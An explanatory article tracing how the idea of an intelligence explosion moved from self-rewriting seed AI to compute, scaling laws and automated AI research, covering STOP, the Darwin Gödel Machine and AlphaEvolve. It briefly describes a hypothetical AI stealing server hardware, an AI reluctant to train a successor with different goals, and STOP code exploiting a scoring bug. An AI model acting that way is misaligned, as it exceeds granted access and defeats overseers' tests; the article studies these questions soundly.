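# How the intelligence explosion was recast around compute and automated AI research

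## What was the original picture of a self-rewriting AI?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, with each gain making the next come sooner. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term in the 1960s. Around 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described it more specifically as one program that reads its own source code, rewrites it, and so becomes better at rewriting it. AI developers now make much of their progress by training large neural networks on expensive chips, and researchers have rebuilt the idea around AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. The two versions assume different things about what makes an AI better and what resources it takes to find out.

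An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and source code is the text in which programmers write it for a computer. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. A computer feeds the network example after example and adjusts the weights slightly as it goes, so that the outputs come closer to the desired ones. Inference is the use of the trained network, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task.

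### From Good's machine to seed AI

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

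Good's argument leaves open how the better machine comes about, but hardware and money were part of the idea from the start. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He reckoned that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons in a human being might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would raise more than a small fraction of that. Where he mentioned a machine improving itself, it did so "by acquiring new equipment", not by editing its own program. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine about its own construction and asking it to design a successor that was both cheaper and larger.

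Yudkowsky moved the emphasis to software. He developed the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and in a longer paper that he drafted in 2002 and published in 2007. The longer paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement" (Yudkowsky, 2002). Recursive self-improvement means that an AI helps improve itself or its successors, whether or not humans still take part.

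The popular version of seed AI is simpler than Yudkowsky's. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches or passes the human level. Yudkowsky thought that programmers would first have to build a general intelligence, however primitive, out of many interdependent parts, and that human work would dominate the early stages of development. In his view, self-improvement would follow from having a seed AI and was not a shortcut to building one.

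Yudkowsky based his case that the later stages would be different on a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human culture is an example. It has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver itself better. He concluded that, since nothing in nature has worked in the strong way, the steady exponential growth of culture sets neither a lower limit on a seed AI's early progress nor an upper limit on its later progress.

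### One cycle, step by step

Yudkowsky divided an AI's understanding of its own code into four stages. In the first, the AI resembles an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing the algorithm. In the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can see that two differently written routines do the same job. In the third, it can connect a measure of usefulness to the algorithm responsible, and can invent and test alternatives. In the fourth, it understands how the parts combine to produce intelligence and can add a new kind of part.

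Suppose an AI at the third stage or above examines the routine that retrieves concepts from its memory. It reads the code to work out what the routine is for, devises another algorithm for the same purpose, and runs both to compare how quickly each returns a concept and how useful the concept is. If the new algorithm does better, the AI replaces the old one with it. Every mental process that draws on stored concepts then works a little better, including the programming skill that found the improvement, so the AI is slightly better at improving the next routine.

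The cycle won't necessarily continue. An optimising compiler run on its own code makes all the changes it can find and then stops, because being faster doesn't help it find more. Yudkowsky called the general problem the ladder question, which asks whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. He said he had no estimate of where on the ladder the process would begin to sustain itself.

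Yudkowsky expected an AI to be good at rewriting its own code because programmers might give it a built-in sense for code, like the one humans have for shapes. Humans evolved with eyes and a visual cortex but with no sense for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. An AI with such a sense could surpass people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

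### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the self-rewriting program as the Gödel machine. While one of its processes acts in the world and collects reward, another searches for proofs about the machine itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its current software, what its designers know of the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

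The machine may rewrite itself only after it has found a proof of a particular statement. If *p* is a candidate rewrite and *U* is expected future reward, the statement is

*U*(switch to *p* now) > *U*(keep the present program and go on searching).

The right-hand side represents continuing the search, which includes the chance of finding something better later. A proof therefore shows both that *p* is an improvement and that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher, which makes the scheme fully self-referential.

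The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms, and requiring a proof greatly limits the rewrites the machine can make. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some rewrites that would help. In practice, the benefit of most changes to a large program also depends on a messy environment, for which nobody has a complete set of axioms. Yudkowsky's seed AI has a less strict requirement, since it can try a change and measure the result. Later programs that edit their own code, such as the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, also rely on tests.

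### Four premises

For the cycle to speed up as Yudkowsky imagined, four things have to be true.

1. The code that matters is legible to the system. The AI can read the part of itself that produces its intelligence and can tell what each piece does. Yudkowsky contrasted this with people, who can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons.
2. A revision is quick and cheap to try. A chip executes billions of steps in sequence every second, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky also expected a young AI to begin with small components that have clear measures of performance, where a test takes little time.
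3. Insight is the scarce input. AI falls short because nobody has found the right design, and making a wrong design larger does not help. An early strategy paper, *The Plan to Singularity*, shows how far this premise reached. A note added after July 2000 withdrew much of the original plan, which had included founding a whole AI industry, in favour of a seed AI built by a private research team. The stated reason was largely a better understanding of seed AI.
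4. Existing hardware is enough. The AI can go a long way by using available chips better, and does not have to wait for the world to manufacture more.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended on hardware as well as cleverness, though the fourth premise is easy to caricature as denying this. In 2002 he allowed that a human brain might have hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a personal computer. He listed the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages, since a project with an important result might attract the money for a much larger cluster of machines, giving its AI hundreds of times as much computing power. He compared this with human evolution, in which the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to other primates over five million years. Under Moore's Law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months, computing power grows sixfold in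 3.9 years.

Hardware was secondary in the original picture. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he worked on, the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, "has little to do with Moore's Law". He credited Good with the idea of an AI that rewrites itself, though Good's own idea was broader.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The fullest statement of the older view came a decade later. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced the dispute to one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more mental work in the next round. The open question was how much mental work each round would yield for the next.

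He illustrated it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The key number was *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced. The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size, the total from a single improvement is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which is 2 when *k* = 0.5, 10 when *k* = 0.9, and unlimited when *k* is 1 or more.

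Delay matters as much as *k*. In the Chicago pile, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, a better algorithm that it can install at once is like an immediate neutron, and a chip factory that takes years to build is like a late one.

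Yudkowsky then described three cases:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an amount of work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more: with *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908 and every later round 6.915.
- In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, as he took it to be for the world economy. No single AI matters much beside billions of people, and growth speeds up gradually as AI systems take over more of the work.
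- In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one even without the slow contributions. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware on existing servers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". Only when these gains run out does it turn to building faster processors, by which time it is clever enough to invent new ways of making them.

The last case is commonly called a "hard takeoff", where takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI at or beyond the human level. It does involve hardware, but Yudkowsky assumed that the early gains need only existing chips and that the AI can acquire them quickly.

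Yudkowsky's main evidence came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. It also concerns a blind search over brains, and does not measure the returns to a programmer, human or artificial, who is trying to improve software. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Yampolskiy (2015), in a survey of self-improving software, analysed how limits on computation restrict it.

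### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson had attacked the third premise in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can dominate most industries. He argued that an investor would want strong reasons to believe such a plan. Bursts of mutual improvement among tools are common, he wrote, but they usually run out soon, and at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

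Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart had the right insights very early, and by 1968 his team could show the public a computer mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools, he wrote, need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

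On this view, capability consists mostly of accumulated content, which no short list of discoveries can replace. The view also weakens the second premise, because people find many small insights only by using a tool, and that takes time.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains rose and Engelbart failed partly because of a difference in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, so this was a case of weak self-improvement. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The Engelbart story does not settle the disagreement, because it is a single case and his project ran out of money. Yudkowsky's reply weakens the analogy, but an AI that can improve its own mind may still have thousands of small things to learn, and the reply gives no reason to think it could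 learn them quickly or alone.

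## What did deep learning change about how an AI could improve itself?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was to be a program that people wrote part by part, so it could read and replace the parts. In the 2010s, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over AI research. People still write code for these systems, but most of it describes how to train a network, and the abilities appear in the weights that training produces. This undermines the assumptions that an AI can read the code behind its abilities and that it can test a revision quickly and with little compute.

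### Weights that nobody can read

A programmer who changes the line that compares two items in a sorting program knows what will happen. A language model, a neural network that produces text, has no such line. Its command of French grammar comes from arithmetic spread over billions of weights, each of which also takes part in many other skills. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is stored as 140 gigabytes of numbers without names or comments.

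The network can't inspect its own workings any better than its developers can. In ordinary use it receives and produces text, and the text it receives doesn't include its weights. Developers could give it the weights, but that would be like giving a person a list of the strengths of all her synapses, from which she would learn very little about how she thinks.

Researchers can read and edit a little of what a model's weights encode. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) changed single facts in a language model by altering the weights of one layer. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers have no comparable method for making a model reason better.

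The dependable way to change the weights is more training, in which the computer uses the error on each example to calculate how to adjust every weight. An AI that edited its weights directly would have to work out useful changes without going through the examples. Some people expect this to become possible because AI systems have learned to predict how proteins fold. Sceptics answer that finding the right change requires the training calculation or something equivalent. Even if direct editing worked, it would also have to use less compute than training for the same improvement, and training already uses compute very effectively.

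### Five parts to improve

A developer, or an AI doing a developer's work, can improve a modern system in five places. The times below are rough.

| Part | Time to change it | Time to test the change |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Hours or days to adjust a trained network; weeks or months to train a large new one | Minutes to days, on a set of tasks |
| The training code | Minutes to days | Minutes or hours for a change that affects only speed; days or weeks of trial runs for one that affects what the network learns |
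| The data | Hours to filter existing text; months to collect new measurements | As long as it takes to train a network on the data |
| The software around a fixed model | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| The chips | Years, including manufacture | Hours or days in simulation; a full test needs the finished chip |

A scaffold is the software around a model. It sends the model requests, gives it tools such as a file editor, and handles its answers. Of the five parts, the scaffold comes closest to the source code of a seed AI, because it is short, readable and quick to test. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system called Live-SWE-Agent that rewrites its own tools in the middle of a job. The drawback is that most of the system's ability lies in the model.

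An AI can generate its own training data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from games it played against itself, and the rules of each game determined who had won. Its learning algorithm, written by people, stayed the same throughout. Most subjects have no automatic way to check results, so an AI that writes its own training examples there can also train on its own mistakes.

### Scaling laws

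Developers use small networks to test changes to what a network learns, because a full-sized run for every test would be impractical. They then extrapolate to larger networks using scaling laws, which are equations that relate a network's error to its size, data and training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error of language models fell along smooth curves as any of these three quantities grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger networks. For ten times the compute, the network should grow about 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and corrected this advice. On their results, size and data should grow in equal proportion, about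 3.2-fold each. Their formula bears the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Lower is better.
- *N* is the number of weights.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because no reader can fully predict a text.
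- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their measurements. *A* and α describe how the loss falls as the network grows, and *B* and β how it falls as the data grow.

The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, or six operations per weight for each token.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights, 70 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took roughly the same compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did perform better. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between weights and data, would lower Chinchilla's loss to about 1.86 and shrink the part above *E* by 29%.

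These papers are now more useful as history than as practical guides. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the data and got noticeably different constants. Developers often train a network on far more data than the formula recommends, since a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards, and they add long stages of training by trial and error that the formula does not cover. The loss is also only an indirect guide to whether a model can do research. The general pattern has still mattered a great deal for the idea of self-improvement, because if the method stays the same, each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one.

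### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is its total compute divided by the rate at which the chips deliver it. A hypothetical run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That rate is what a chip achieves in practice, allowing for time spent waiting for memory and other chips.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

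A seed AI could replace one of its routines and see the effect almost at once. With deep learning, a better training method produces a better model only after a full training run of, say, ten weeks, though the same cluster could run a trial with a thousandth of the compute in under two hours. How much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion depends largely on how well small trials predict the results of large runs.

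### Is recursive self-improvement irrelevant to deep learning?

Some critics have concluded that deep learning makes it harder for an AI to improve itself. Training searches for weights that work, so the resulting model has no tidy modules that an AI could inspect and rebuild. The AI could still help to train a successor, but large training runs cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars. If each step in ability takes a larger multiple of compute, the cycle of improvement slows down unless spending and the supply of chips also grow.

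The critics also doubt that better algorithms would make up the difference. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that any algorithm needs a minimum amount of computation. A program that sorts *n* items by comparing them in pairs, for example, needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. If thinking in general has similar limits, even an AI that could rewrite itself freely would soon have little left to gain from better algorithms.

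Defenders of the idea reply that weights are like compiled code. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. To improve the program, she edits the source and compiles it again. In deep learning, the source is the readable code that defines the network, prepares the data and runs the training, and training acts as the compiler. An AI therefore doesn't need to understand its own weights to improve its successor, because it can edit that code and train again.

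The comparison is right about where the editing happens, but it makes deep learning systems seem easier to modify than they are. Compiling usually takes seconds or minutes, not 72 days. More importantly, training code does not specify what the network will be able to do, whereas source code specifies what the compiled program will do. No line of training code is responsible for good reasoning, so an AI trying to improve its reasoning has to guess at a change and run an experiment, as human researchers do. In Yudkowsky's third stage of self-understanding, an AI connects a measure of usefulness to the algorithm responsible. With deep learning, it has to infer that connection statistically.

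Retraining also produces an entirely new network, whereas a seed AI could rewrite its memory routine without changing its goals. An AI with goals of its own might be reluctant to train a successor, because it could not be sure that the successor would share them.

The argument that some problems require a minimum amount of computation is weaker than it looks. Proofs of such minimums describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, but they reveal little about how far present methods are from the best possible. For example, 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Computer scientists believe that its worst cases take exponentially long to solve. People are very bad at solving it in their heads, but they have written programs that solve many large cases quickly. An AI could likewise go far beyond human ability by making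 special-purpose tools, long before it reached a mathematical limit.

So the critics have a good case against a program that edits its own code line by line, but not against a system that improves the process that produces its successors. Against such a system, they can still object that each cycle costs a lot and takes a long time. In terms of Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction, a better training method now acts like a delayed neutron rather than a prompt one, while a better scaffold still takes effect at once.

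### Systems that rewrite their scaffold

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied the self-rewriting cycle to a scaffold. They wrote a short program, the improver, which takes a solution to some task, a utility function that scores solutions, and a language model. The improver asks the model for better versions of the solution and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, the researchers then gave it its own code to improve. One round is

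*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*),

where *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* is the average score that an improver reaches when it works on a set of test tasks. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and its weights never changed. For this reason the researchers wrote that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement".

The main test task used strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that indicates whether a hidden selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. The average score across five runs rose over one to three rounds, though a single run could get worse from one round to the next. GPT-4 proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each of them further. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on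 five tasks it hadn't been tuned for. It raised the score on 3SAT from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on assigning facilities to locations only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Whether the cycle raised or lowered scores depended on the frozen model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average scores fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. The scoring could also go wrong. In an early version, the generated code returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. A system that relies on tests, rather than the proofs Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required, can accept an "improvement" that only exploits a mistake in the test.

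The *Darwin Gödel Machine* does something similar with a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Each round picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own Python code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code. Mediocre agents are kept too, because better ones may later descend from them.

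The run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, lasted 80 rounds and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model. The share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a similar run that used OpenAI's o3-mini for the tests raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible engineering: viewing a file by lines instead of all at once, making several attempts at a problem, and calling a model again to pick the best attempt. Language models have probably seen SWE-bench problems in their training data, but this alone cannot explain the gain, since the model was the same before and after.

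In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes to later agents. That run improved early and then tapered off, which suggests that the agents in the main run had become better at modifying code as well as at solving the test problems. The main run took about two weeks, and its best agent still did worse than the leading closed-source agents. The researchers left open whether a longer run would catch up and named the underlying model as a limit. How much the new scaffold helped also depended on the model. On a set of 200 problems, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but raised o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

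An AI agent that programs well is not necessarily good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a perfect rating of this kind would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the rating from the descendants it has produced so far.

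*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure itself editable. In the earlier system, a fixed piece of code turned test results into an instruction for the next change. The new system can rewrite that step too, and it added a lasting memory and a record of its own performance. On Polyglot, it gained about as much as the earlier system. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where skill at the task is little help in rewriting code. An improvement procedure developed on those two tasks also produced better agents for grading Olympiad-level mathematics, so part of what the system learned was general.

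The language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Of these results, the transfer to mathematics still comes closest to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, because the part of the system that makes improvements got better.

### AlphaEvolve and the training code

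None of these systems changed the model itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has changed training code and chip designs. A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may rewrite and supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores each version. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the next proposals draw on a database of earlier versions.

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used the system of that name to speed up a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on Google's chips during the training of Gemini. AlphaEvolve changed how the kernel divides a large multiplication into blocks but left the mathematical operation the same, so tests only had to measure speed. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with rules written by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers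 had previously needed.

Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Even reducing the kernel's time to zero would have shortened the run by only about 5%. On the illustrative 72-day run, a 1% saving is about 17 hours.

AlphaEvolve's other gains were of similar size. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a forthcoming chip, a saving that other design software found independently at a later stage. The Gemini models that proposed all these changes did not change themselves, and a faster kernel speeds up only the training of later models. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and put the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve at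 "on the order of months".

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's next chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store of data, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than 1%, but these are Google DeepMind's own claims, and it does not report how efficient Klarna's code was to begin with. Google's experts had already worked hard on Gemini's code, which left less room for improvement.

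AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that can score each candidate automatically, and the computing time each score takes limits what it can try. Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. That is plenty for timing a kernel and enough to train a small network, but the illustrative full-sized training run would use about 350 million chip-hours.

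## Does the bitter lesson rule out a takeoff driven by insight?

AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's systems were around 1% each. A takeoff driven by insight would need ideas that bring far larger gains on existing chips. Many researchers doubt that an AI could find such ideas. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the field in which systems learn by trial, error and reward.

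### What Sutton argued

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributed this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Most researchers, he wrote, work as if their system's computing power were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve the system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available. Hand-built knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use the extra power does better.

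He gave four cases:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a deep search through possible moves, with special hardware. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess dismissed this as brute force.
- In Go, search won again 20 years later, helped by games of self-play from which the program learned to judge positions. Earlier attempts to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game proved irrelevant, or worse.
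- In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings which sequences of sounds are likely, and which did much more computation.
- In computer vision, researchers once had programs look for edges, cylinders or hand-designed features. Modern networks keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image.

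In each of the essay's cases, one idea beat another because it could use more computation. That is a narrower claim than the one people often take from the essay, that ideas do not matter. Hidden Markov models, convolution and learning from self-play were all inventions, and the extra computing power achieved little until, as Sutton wrote, "a means was found to put it to good use". Finding a method that scales is itself an insight. Econlib's 2026 reading of the essay makes the related point that human insight, which once went into encoding intelligence directly, now goes into steering systems that learn.

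Sutton also chose his cases in hindsight from methods that had succeeded, and did not count the general methods that used a great deal of computation and still failed. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted the lesson for problems that are close enough to search and learning, and asked how far that class of problems extends.

Sutton is not sure that language models fit his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they can use enormous amounts of computation, but said that they also build in human knowledge, because they learn by imitating text that people wrote, and that the supply of this text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of an approach built on human knowledge losing to a more general one. Developers now also train these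 models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to what Sutton recommends, though the training still starts from human text.

### From the lesson to a slow takeoff

The argument against an insight-driven takeoff goes roughly like this:

1. Past gains in AI came from computation.
2. A system with better ideas therefore gains little unless it also gets more computation.
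3. The supply of compute therefore sets the pace of takeoff.

The first step is partly right. Sutton compared methods with one another, not more computing with better methods, so his cases cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to estimate this for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the best-known estimate as more than four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from better algorithms over a decade, and seven from more compute. By this estimate, compute contributed more, but ideas still contributed a great deal.

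Even if most past gains came from compute, a new idea can still produce large gains on existing computers. Chinchilla beat Gopher with roughly the same training compute because its designers divided that compute differently between model size and training data. The researcher Anson Ho gives a larger example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects.

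Sutton's reasoning also depends on computers improving over time. Researchers who build human knowledge into their systems lose out because computers get better while they work. A fast takeoff might last only months, too short for the stock of chips to change much. That is close to the constant-compute case, which Sutton set aside as unrealistic for human researchers. His lesson is about which kind of research wins over years and decades, so it is not a prediction about what a very fast researcher could do in a short time with a fixed set of machines.

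The third step depends on how large the available ideas are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. An idea that cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 100 would have the same effect as soon as a developer trained a model with it. Growth in compute determines the pace of progress only if ideas of that size do not exist, are too hard to find, or do not work at the present scale.

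### AlphaGo Zero, the brain and the scaling hypothesis

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Go two years before Sutton's essay. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, started with only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had a simpler design than that version and needed only four of Google's AI chips to play.

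In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero's success against Hanson, who had argued that capability consists mostly of accumulated content. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program did better without it. Yudkowsky concluded that a good architecture could replace a lot of content, and that one laboratory could therefore quickly pull far ahead. Hanson replied that success at one board game was weak evidence about how many different tools a general intelligence would need.

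AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton at least as well as Yudkowsky, because its insight was real but took a great deal of compute to use. The program could play on four chips, but training it took far more. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the training used about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

The human brain is better evidence that much more efficient methods exist. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical 72-day training run described earlier uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times as much. If a network could learn as efficiently as a person, the same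 chips could give it thirty years of experience in under four hours.

That figure is very uncertain. Some of Carlsmith's estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which would put the ratio anywhere from 50,000 down to 5. The calculation also leaves out the long evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. And the existence of an efficient learner does not show that anyone can find out how it works. People have wanted to close this gap for years, but Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI systems have become much better at learning from few examples. He suspects that developers have mostly given them broader and better data.

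Yudkowsky himself warned against using the brain to predict when AI would arrive. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) mainly criticized a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which compared the compute needed for advanced AI with estimates for brains and evolution. He argued that a program need not use computation the way a brain does, so the brain's compute reveals little about how much a program needs. That amount, he said, depends on what the builders know, and a new kind of method can change it abruptly. Cotra's forecast assumed that algorithms would improve, but smoothly. Ho's essay for Epoch AI mentions a later criticism that she underestimated the rate of improvement, so her median date of about 2050 may have been more than a decade too late.

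This objection weakens any forecast that assumes a fixed compute requirement, though it does not show that a method needing much less compute is within reach. The brain's efficiency is a reason to think there is room for improvement, but we can't estimate from it how much research the improvement would take.

The strongest statement on the other side came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom Patel describes as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern distinguished two views. On the weak hypothesis, people must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, and compute matters because the parts are large. On the strong hypothesis, which he favoured, researchers need only one architecture that scales, and larger networks trained on more data will then develop more sophisticated behaviour without further breakthroughs.

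His main evidence was GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many weights. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This surprised people who had expected such learning to need a new mechanism.

If the strong scaling hypothesis is true, scaling is enough to produce very capable AI, but other routes could exist and might need less compute. Gwern and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether another major idea was needed. Even if Gwern was right that none was, an AI that found one could still save a great deal of compute. The hypothesis also applies only once someone has found an architecture that scales, which itself takes at least one insight.

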